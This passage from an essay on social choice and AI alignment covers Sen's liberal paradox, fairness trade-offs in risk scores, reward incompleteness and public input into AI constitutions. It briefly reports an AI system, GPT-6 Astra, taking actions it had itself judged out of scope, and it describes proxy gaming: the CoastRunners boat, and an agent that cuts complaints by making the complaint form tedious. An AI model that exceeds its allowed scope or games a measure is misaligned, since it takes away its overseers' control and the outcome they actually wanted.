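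The agent could also draw one resident at random and choose that person's favourite, which gives the terrace a 60% chance, the laundry room 30% and lower charges 10%. Nobody gains by lying, because a resident's report matters only if the agent draws that resident. Gibbard showed in 1977 that, with three or more options, only draws of this kind give nobody a reason to lie and never pick an option when everyone prefers another. But the agent would choose lower charges one time in ten, even though nine residents prefer the laundry room to lower charges.

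### Two people and one book

Individual rights can also conflict with unanimous preferences. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) proves, without requiring independence, that no rule that accepts every combination of rankings can simultaneously avoid cycles, respect unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each.

In Sen's example, two men called Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Lewd would enjoy reading the book but would rather make Prude read it. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it.

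| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book himself. Lewd prefers reading it to leaving it unread, so "Lewd reads it" must rank above "nobody reads it". Prude prefers leaving it unread to reading it, so "nobody reads it" must rank above "Prude reads it". Under these two rights alone, Lewd reads the book. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, and respecting that preference puts "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", which makes the ranking circular.

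The building's agent therefore can't always both protect individual claims and avoid results that all the residents would reject. If it checks individual claims before applying a group rule, as it should with Ben's photograph, it will sometimes produce a result that they would all reject.

One reply is that the two men could make a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Both would prefer this result to the one their separate choices would produce. Each would be giving up a right voluntarily, which is a normal way to use a right.

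If agents made this contract, each would need authority to give up its principal's right. An instruction to "get me the best result" probably doesn't give it that authority, and predicting that both men would agree is not the same as getting their agreement. The agents would also have to enforce the promise. Once Prude has the book, he would rather leave it unread, so Lewd's agent would need some way to check what Prude does at home. Both men might reasonably refuse to be supervised like that over a novel.

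Another reply is to restrict which preferences count. The paradox arises only when people have preferences about choices that belong to somebody else, which economists call meddlesome preferences. If each man's agent reports only whether its principal wants to read the book himself, the shared preference for making Prude read it disappears, and Lewd reads it.

This requires the agents to separate meddlesome preferences from legitimate ones, which they can't do from a record of someone's choices. The family next door has preferences about what the residents do on their own roof, and Ben has one about what Ana posts. Both are legitimate because the noise and the photograph affect them directly. Someone has to decide where each person's private sphere ends before an agent can exclude any preference.

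Some critics object that Sen's condition misdescribes rights. On their view, Prude's right lets him choose whether to read the book, but does not determine how society should rank the results. An agent can respect that right by leaving the choice to him. This avoids the contradiction, though the two men may still end up with one result when both would prefer another.

### Equal errors for unequal groups

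Measures of fairness can also conflict when no preferences are involved. Suppose the residents rent out a flat, and their agent flags applicants who are likely to fall behind with the rent. The applicants come from two groups of 100 people, X and Y. In group X, 50 people would fall behind, and in group Y, 20 would, so the groups' base rates are 50% and 20%.

A designer might want three error measures to be the same in both groups:

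- **Precision:** the share of flagged applicants who would in fact fall behind.
- **Miss rate:** the share of applicants who would fall behind whom the agent does not flag.
- **False-positive rate:** the share of reliable applicants whom the agent flags.

Suppose precision is 80% and the miss rate is 20% in both groups. The agent then flags 40 of the 50 unreliable applicants in group X and 16 of the 20 in group Y. A precision of 80% means there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones.

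| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Reliable applicants | 50 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A reliable applicant from group X is four times as likely to get a flag as one from group Y. No adjustment can prevent this while the other two measures stay as they are. If p is a group's base rate,

false-positive rate = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − precision)/precision × p/(1 − p)

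The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this relation in 2017 to show that, when two groups have different base rates, a predictor with equal precision and equal miss rates for both must have different false-positive rates. The exception is a predictor whose flags are all correct, since its false-positive rate is zero in both groups.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for predictors that give each person a risk score between 0 and 1. They wanted scores to be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people in the group with a score of 0.3 would fall behind. They also wanted the average score among people who fall behind to be the same in both groups, and likewise among people who don't.

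If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate. Let y be the average score of those who fall behind and x the average of those who don't. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, so

x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p)

If y is 0.8 in both groups, x is 0.20 in group X and 0.05 in group Y. The two values of x can be equal only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect (y = 1). Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that approximately satisfying all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

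Both papers followed a dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high score predicted reoffending about equally well in both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the two groups.

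The best measure depends on what the flag is for. If the residents reject every applicant the agent flags, reliable people miss out on a home because of the agent's mistakes, and there is a strong case for comparing false-positive rates. If a flag only leads to an offer of help with budgeting, failing to flag someone who needs help may be worse, so the miss rate matters more. Equal precision is useful when people act on the flags, because it means they have no reason to take a flag less seriously for one group than for the other.

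Equalising a measure across groups does not always help anyone. The agent could match the false-positive rates by flagging another 12 reliable applicants from group Y. Both groups would then have a rate of 20%, but precision in group Y would fall from 80% to 50%, and nobody in group X would be better off.

The philosopher Brian Hedden went further in 2021 and argued that unequal false-positive rates need not be unfair. Even a predictor that judges each individual as accurately as possible can produce them when one group contains more high-risk people. His argument is a good reason not to treat unequal rates as proof of bias, but it assumes the data are sound. If landlords have recorded late payments more diligently for group X, its base rate of 50% may be too high, and equal precision on those records would hide the mistake. Collecting better evidence about each applicant could reduce the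 errors in both groups, which no choice of fairness measure can do.

### What the theorems rule out

The political scientist William Riker argued that Arrow's theorem undermines the idea of government by the will of the people. A designer might similarly conclude that it doesn't matter which rule the agent uses, since every rule fails in some way.

That doesn't follow, because some failures are much worse than others. An agent could always rank the options in the opposite order to Carla. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls someone in Carla's position an "inverse dictator" and notes that such a rule fails only one of Arrow's conditions, weak Pareto. Pairwise majority also fails only one. In the building, the two rules even produce the same ranking, with the terrace first and lower charges last. But the rule that contradicts Carla would reverse every unanimous preference, while majority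 voting goes wrong only when there is a cycle.

Designers should therefore judge a rule by how often it is likely to fail and who suffers when it does, rather than by how many conditions it violates. Majority voting would often produce cycles in large groups if every combination of rankings were equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. An agent that uses majority voting could check for a cycle each time and use a second method if it finds one. This small amount of extra work is worthwhile for a rule that people understand.

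### Priority, weights or judgement

Designers who accept that principles conflict still need a way to decide between them. They can put the principles in a fixed order, give each one a weight, or have the agent judge each case.

A fixed order is easy to predict and check. If individual claims come first, the agent will not publish Ben's photograph, however much the other residents would enjoy it. But a lower principle matters only when the higher ones leave a choice open. If the minimum utility came before the total, the agent would impose a large loss on nine residents to give the tenth, who is worst off, a tiny gain.

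Weights allow compromises. Suppose the agent maximises

(1 − t) × average utility + t × lowest utility

where t, between 0 and 1, sets how much the worst-off resident matters. The agent chooses the terrace if t is below about 0.26, lower charges if it is above about 0.44, and the laundry room in between. Everyone can see the trade-off, but the residents could argue about t just as they argued about the rule. Weights also suit consent badly, for the same reason that a penalty did.

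Another way to combine principles is to treat them as voters. The sum, the product and the minimum each rank the three options, and two of them rank the laundry room above each alternative. However, Arrow's theorem may apply to principles as well as people. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that it does not, because a moral value, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a procedure need not handle every possible combination of rankings. Her argument is less useful to someone designing an agent in advance, who doesn't yet know the residents' tastes. A principle such as "maximise the sum" will rank the same three options differently depending on those tastes.

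Ranking principles can also make an agent's explanations misleading. In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) study a method that takes an ordered list of axioms and follows the first one that leaves only one possible outcome. They prove that its decisions can violate the axioms on the list, because an axiom may concern how a rule behaves across all cases, not just the one being decided.

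Suppose the agent uses pairwise majority when one option beats all the others and the Borda count when there is a cycle. In the cyclic example it would choose the terrace, which has the highest Borda score, and a resident who insists on the Borda count might be satisfied to hear that the agent used it. But the residents' actual preferences contain no cycle, and with those preferences the agent would have chosen the terrace over the Borda winner, the laundry room. If this resident cares about the rule and not just the result, the agent should describe the whole procedure.

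Judging each case separately lets an agent deal with situations that nobody foresaw, and it is hard to avoid entirely. Halpern and colleagues note that even when a model is trained on a written constitution, resolving conflicts between the constitution's principles still requires discretion. But an agent that uses discretion may treat similar cases differently, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether a judgement was sound or merely convenient.

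Choosing whatever satisfies the most people in each case can also leave fewer people satisfied overall. In an example from Abramowitz and Mattei, one person cares only about the right result in each case, while two others each insist on a different rule. An agent that picks the most widely acceptable rule case by case switches between the two rules and follows neither consistently, so it satisfies only the person who cares about results. Keeping to one of the rules would always satisfy at least one person, and sometimes two.

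For the building, a sensible arrangement is to put claims such as Ben's first and to have the residents set the weights for the shared budget before they know the options. The agent would still need judgement to decide whether something is a personal claim. A fixed order also does not settle conflicts between claims of the same rank, as when one resident objects to replacing the lift and another objects to leaving it broken. The agent then has to compare the two harms or look for a plan that both residents will accept.

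## What is lost between a principle and its formula, and who may choose it

Suppose the residents agree that their agent should spend the repair fund on whoever needs it most. The agent's designers then have to translate "need" into something the agent can calculate, and each step of that translation can add an error.

| Step | What the designers might do | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a conception | Take "need" to mean how badly a fault disrupts someone's life, not how little they can pay | Wrong meaning: some residents meant something else |
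| Choose a stand-in | Count the complaints from each flat | Proxy error: complaints and need come apart |
| Collect reports | Put a complaints form online | Response error: people's answers vary, or they don't answer |
| Fit a model | Predict complaints from the age and condition of each flat | Model error: predictions differ from what people would report |
| Optimise | Choose whatever minimises predicted complaints | Over-optimisation: the agent lowers the number without meeting the need |

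The dispute over the COMPAS risk scores began at the first step, the choice of a conception of fairness. ProPublica and the company behind the program used different but reasonable conceptions, and a court could not have chosen between them just by getting more accurate data.

Facebook's news feed is an example of proxy error. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, cite research suggesting that optimising for clicks may damage people's long-term engagement with a social network, which Facebook acknowledged. Edelman and colleagues describe a chain of proxies, in which a person's wish for connection becomes "daily active users" for the platform, then views of advertisements, then quarterly revenue.

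The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that if a school pays teachers by test scores, they will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may therefore work better, even though it doesn't reward performance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to AI, suggesting that designers may get better behaviour by rewarding an agent less for what they can measure. For example, an agent that gains nothing from a fall in complaints has no reason to hide the complaints form.

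### The same question on different days

Designers usually ask people for their moral views once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked the same people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

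In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. They gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy questions and 86 to 88% of the time on three hard ones. Only five people answered all six questions the same way every time. These percentages compare each answer with the person's most common one, which a designer who asks only once can't identify, so they make people look more consistent than a comparison of two single answers would. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that a person's two answers to the same hard question would differ nearly one time in five.

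On one of the hard questions, people took 13.7 seconds on average over answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the rest, so haste does not seem to be the cause of the inconsistency. They also changed their answers more when their other choices suggested that they saw the two patients as nearly equal. Some of them probably had no settled preference to report. A change of mind over a close call matters a great deal to the patient, even if it matters little to the person answering.

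Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. With one standard method, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people.

Much of this disagreement came from fitting the models to only 60 answers, which are too few to determine a rule. When the researchers simulated respondents who always applied one fixed rule, models fitted to different sessions of those answers agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. More than half of the disagreement between models of a real person could therefore arise without any change of mind. This share is approximate because real people's rules may be easier or harder to learn than the simulated one.

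Asking more questions would help with this, but their order matters. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that people's first few choices can be unstable and may not reflect what they later prefer. It also distinguishes people's choices between actions from the values behind those choices. For example, a doctor can consistently believe that equality matters more than efficiency and still waver between two patients.

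### Why optimising makes errors worse

Averaging often cancels random errors, as it did with digital twins' mistakes about individual voters when the twins were used to estimate a whole group's views. The errors do not cancel when an agent picks the option with the highest estimate. Suppose 20 repair plans are all worth exactly 60, and the agent's estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 5. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 69. If the agent considers 1,000 such plans, the highest estimate will be about 76. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and it is worse for agents that can generate more plans.

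The loss is larger when some options score well because of a flaw in the measure. The boat in CoastRunners circled to collect points because its designers used points as a stand-in for winning. In the building, the agent could reduce complaints by making the complaint form so tedious that only the most persistent residents finish it.

### Contracts with gaps

People who hire other people also fail to write down everything they want. In economics, a complete contract specifies what each side must do, and what it gets, in every possible circumstance. Even a simple contract to deliver peas on Tuesday for a fixed price is incomplete, because it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Complete contracts are practically impossible because nobody can foresee every circumstance, covering even the foreseeable ones takes time and money, and a court can't enforce a term about something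 it can't verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or trust a judge to fill it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons that contracts are, so designers should expect gaps instead of treating them as accidents. They use the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward does not cover vases. A human worker with an equally brief contract would walk round it.

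The worker does so because her contract includes more than its written terms. Courts read implied terms into it, and her employer can charge her for the damage or dismiss her. Other people may think less of her, and she may feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they make the agreement, so the employer can leave vases out of the contract. But he can't add whatever he likes afterwards, because she can expect a court to reject an unreasonable demand, such as finishing the job after he has locked her out.

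Adding "do not break vases" to the robot's reward would not solve the problem. The boxes might hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, and then nobody would care about the vase. Or those same people might hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery. A general instruction to disturb as little as possible fails too, since moving boxes is a disturbance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an agent needs a substitute for the worker's knowledge of her community. It should predict what people around it would judge wrongful and count that as a loss.

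An agent built on a modern language model would probably walk round the vase, because it has learned what upsets people from a huge amount of text. But the worker also has a reason to act on what she knows, since she pays for the breakage, and nobody can fine the agent. An agent can also break implied terms that it has recognised, as GPT-6 Astra did when it took actions it had identified as out of scope.

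### Preferences or values

The kidney study recorded which patient people chose but not why, and most training data also leave out the reasons for people's choices. The computer scientist Stuart Russell defended building on preferences in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that the machine should remain uncertain about what those preferences are. By preferences he meant everything a person cares about. The designer then does not have to decide what is good for people, and people's choices can show that the designer has misunderstood them.

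Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors replied in 2024 that preferences do not capture everything people value. They argued that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. The building's agent, for example, has a role like a treasurer's, and a good treasurer keeps receipts even if none of the ten residents has ever wanted to see one.

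Edelman and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan, extend the criticism to attempts to correct preferences. Some economists leave out choices made under the influence of addiction, and others use what people would choose with full information. But someone has to decide which influences to exclude and what counts as full information, and they can't settle that by appeal to preferences. Even choosing what to ask people about their values takes a theory of value. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer might ask when they would tell a hurtful truth, but choosing that question requires knowing what integrity involves.

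Preferences also leave out the arguments people use to change one another's minds. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another may want limits because some speech threatens people's dignity. Preference data show only that the groups rank the options differently, which makes their disagreement look like a difference in taste.

Edelman and colleagues also object to writing values down in ordinary language. A moderation system that follows a written ban on slurs may exclude members of the minority the ban is meant to protect for using a word they have reclaimed. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. When someone asks for help with their health, an assistant with such a model might find out that they want energy and enjoyment more than a longer life. Like a grammar,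 the model would restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values to hold.

Edelman and colleagues want a grammar that separates values such as love and community from tastes, fads and addictions. A defender of preferences can ask who writes it. In the building, a supporter of the terrace might say that it would create community, while the resident in group C wants to pay less. If the agent treats the first as a value and the second as a taste, she loses before anyone counts her preference. Utilities leave out too much about her, but they do include her wish to pay less.

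Critics of preferences also find it hard to avoid using them. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method for learning written principles from people's reasons and values, but the researchers tested it by asking 51 people which of two constitutions they preferred. Participants answered once for themselves and once for governing AI for the whole US population. The second question invites people to judge a shared standard, which is closer to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had in mind.

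### Norms and repairs

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose norms as a third kind of input. A norm is a stable pattern in what a group tolerates and what it punishes, so no amount of data about one person's preferences will reveal it. Preferences may themselves result from norms, as when someone avoids an action because they expect others to disapprove. Hadfield uses the term "normative competence" for the ability to notice disapproval, work out which behaviour caused it, and act differently next time. An agent with this ability could learn not to schedule drilling on Sunday mornings, even though no resident had forbidden it. It could also learn from the complaints of the family next door, who can't give it instructions.

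People enforce bad norms as well as good ones. If four residents glare at any tenant who sits in the garden, an agent that reads disapproval may learn to keep tenants out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include courts among the sources an agent should consult, so it might also learn that the law forbids excluding tenants. That helps only where the law is better than the neighbours' norm. Norms have often improved because some people broke them and put up with the disapproval, which an agent trained to avoid disapproval would not do.

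Other writers doubt that designers need the right principle before they start. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, borrows the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory from political philosophy. Ideal theorists first work out what perfect justice would be and then turn to the real world, while non-ideal theorists start from existing injustices and try to reduce them. Pattison argues that RLHF is non-ideal, because annotators judge which of two answers is better and developers reduce known harms, without anybody describing a perfectly just model.

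Amartya Sen, who made the best-known argument for working this way, points out that you can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest. Aiming at an ideal can also mislead people who can't reach it, which Pattison discusses as the problem of the second best. Suppose the ideal entrance for the wheelchair user has a ramp and an automatic door, but the residents can afford only one of them. A ramp alone would be closer to the ideal than a lift at the back entrance, but only the lift would get her inside, because she can't open the door at the top of the ramp.

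The philosopher A. John Simmons objected to Sen that climbing the higher of two small peaks may be a mistake if it leads away from the highest one. Pattison thinks the progress of RLHF weakens this objection, since models have improved without anyone knowing where the highest peak is. But RLHF does have a target, which is the Borda ranking under the conditions set out earlier, and people can criticise that target more easily once it is stated.

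Piecemeal repair also depends on somebody noticing the harm, so it favours people who complain. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* tries to correct for this by treating attending to people's needs and adjusting to their feedback as continuing duties that complement optimising outcomes. Pattison, too, allows ideals as a supplementary guide in long-term planning, positive duties and alignment across cultures.

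### Three choices before the first vote

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, explains why a designer who follows society's values to avoid imposing a principle must still make choices. Someone must decide who counts (standing), how to find out what they value (measurement) and how to combine the results (aggregation). Society's values can't settle these questions, because there is no single set of values to consult until someone has made the choices. Baum cites Prasad's name for this difficulty, the "democratic imposition problem".

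In the building, six of the ten residents prefer the terrace to the laundry room. If the four members of the family next door also have standing and prefer the laundry room, the terrace loses with six votes out of 14. If the agent measures approval instead of preference, the laundry room wins even among the residents, by nine approvals to six. The earlier comparison of six rules showed how much the third choice matters.

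Each choice also offers a way to cheat, since a designer can give standing only to allies, ask loaded questions, or draw voting districts to suit one side. People outside the design team can change the population that the system measures. In Baum's most extreme example, someone kills everybody who holds rival views, and an AI system that follows the values of everyone alive then finds complete agreement. On a smaller scale, a resident could rent a spare flat only to people who share his tastes.

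Changing people's values is not always wrong, since teaching and honest argument do it. Baum therefore says that designers need an ethical standard to tell good influence from bad, and that they can't derive it from society's combined values. They could instead use an ethical framework that does not combine people's values at all, but someone would have to choose that framework too.

### A constitution from a thousand people

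In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried to share some of these choices with the public. They used constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers against written principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on one another's. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 275 statements remained. On average, each person voted on fewer than 40 statements.

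The researchers did not simply keep the most popular statements. They used a program to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, A and B, and scored each statement s by

consensus(s) = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B)

where each P is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees. Statements scoring above about 0.723 went into the constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. Group A contained about two thirds of the participants. A statement supported by everyone in A and 70% of B would score 0.70 and fail, even though 89% of all participants supported it. One with 86% support in each group would score 0.74 and pass. The formula therefore protects group B, but it does nothing for a minority too small or scattered to form a group. The number of groups also matters, since 86% support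 in each of three groups would score only 0.64.

The researchers made many other choices themselves. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people's answers had caused problems in trials. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They also removed the statement that an AI should report illegal activity, because the model couldn't do so. An agent with access to e-mail can report it, so a temporary technical limit restricted what the public could ask for.

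About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test.

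Yet the public model's answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to Americans' answers across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. People who want an impartial chatbot do not necessarily want one that shares their views, so similarity of opinion is a poor test of whether a model follows the public's wishes.

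The experiment left two large gaps. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its constitution. They also did not ask the public what the model should do when principles conflict, so the model had to resolve those conflicts itself.

OpenAI has consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI later compared the document with the judgements of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. It adopted some of the changes this comparison suggested and rejected others, citing practical difficulties. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company continues to revise individual parts of the document and invest in public feedback. The public's role is advisory, and OpenAI makes the final decisions. *Crypto x AI, AI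 x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, finds clear evidence that the major companies have explored democratic methods but little sign that they have meaningfully adopted them.

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries building their own models should write constitutions with their citizens, then keep testing, criticising and revising them. It argues that such a project has a democratic legitimacy that commercial AI lacks. A government that citizens can vote out does have a better claim than a company to decide public questions. But the officials who run the consultation still make Baum's three choices, and a government has its own reasons to prefer some answers.

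### Voting on the rule

The residents could choose the agent's rule themselves, for example by voting on axioms with the ordered list described earlier, which Schmidtlein and Endriss proposed in 2023. They would then argue about what a fair rule should be like instead of about the terrace. Abramowitz and Mattei extend the idea to cover more of what people care about, which may be only the result, only the rule, or a mixture of the two. In one of their examples, a researcher insists on a plurality vote for the best paper but accepts any rule if his own paper wins.

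Suppose residents have to choose between pairwise majority, the Borda count and unanimous approval, and everyone knows that these rules lead to the terrace, the laundry room and lower charges respectively. Residents who think like that researcher will judge each rule by what it would produce, so a vote on rules will become a vote on results.

| Rule for choosing the rule | Rule it selects | Result |
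|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Pairwise majority | Roof terrace |
| Borda count | Borda count | Laundry room |
| Unanimous approval | Unanimous approval | Lower charges |

Every rule selects itself, so the vote can't decide between them. The residents would need another rule for voting on the rules, then another to choose that one, and so on. Looking for a rule that always selects itself doesn't help either. The economist Semih Koray proved in 2000 that, among rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimous wishes, only dictatorships select themselves against every possible set of rivals.

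The regress stops if everyone actually agrees at some stage, because a unanimous decision doesn't need a rule for counting votes. The ten residents are more likely to agree on a rule before they know the options. Even then, a resident who has lost the last five votes can roughly predict how they would fare under majority rule.

Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson suggested another stopping point in 2004. They call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative rule could defeat it in a vote held under the rule itself. Suppose ten residents need seven votes to change anything, including the voting rule. If only six want to switch to a simple majority, the existing rule survives. Self-stability explains why some rules last but not why anyone should accept them, since a rule that requires unanimity for every change will almost always survive, even after people discover that it is unfair.

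Another reply is that some principles apply before any vote. A vote has little authority over people it excludes without good reason, so its organisers must already treat everyone it would bind as equals. This gives the residents grounds to reject a rule that ignores group C, but not to choose between the Borda count and a majority vote. They could start with either and agree to review it in a year, as *Living constitutions* recommends for AI, though the first rule would still have an advantage because it would govern the review.

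### Good results and the right to decide

Suppose the company that supplies the building's agent changes its formula without telling anyone. The agent now picks the laundry room, which nine of the ten residents approve of. They may be pleased with the result and still object that the company had no right to choose it for them. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) argues that people should treat an AI system as the outcome of a political process in which human beings with conflicting aims contest what it should do. They can then ask separately whether its behaviour is correct and whether the process behind it was legitimate.

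A correct answer isn't enough to make a decision legitimate, for two reasons. First, several companies might each be able to produce an equally good result, and they can't all have the right to decide. Second, people disagree about which results are good, so a company that claims authority because its choices are good is asking its opponents to accept the judgement they dispute.

Instrumentalist philosophers think results matter more than this allows. They value democracy because it tends to protect rights, keep the peace and make people better off. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, tests this view by imagining an "algocrat", an AI ruler that forms its own judgements about justice and the common good. If the algocrat reliably governed better than elected politicians, a consistent instrumentalist would have to say that people ought to hand power to it.

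Others value democracy because it expresses equality. Giving some people more power than others seems to mark them as wiser or worthier. Lechterman doubts that this argument rules out an algocrat, which would not live among people as their social superior. This underestimates the argument, because somebody would have to build and maintain the algocrat, and whoever could change its formula would have power over everyone else.

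Lechterman sees more promise in the value of self-government. People ruled by a machine, however well, could not regard their society as something they had made. It is unclear how much this matters compared with a large reduction in injustice, and many people might accept the exchange. In a 2021 IE University survey that he cites, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. But supporting the idea in a survey is not the same as authorising a particular system to govern.

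Legitimacy also matters after something has gone wrong, when somebody has to answer for the decision. Dai draws on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who hold that an agent can be responsible only if it can make moral judgements and has control over its choice. Dai doubts that an AI system has that control in many of the cases where it might do harm. In those cases the people who chose its formula must answer for the harm, which they can do only if others know who they are and what they chose. The residents can call their designers to a meeting, change the formula or dismiss the agent, but the family next door cannot, even if the formula gives full weight to the noise.
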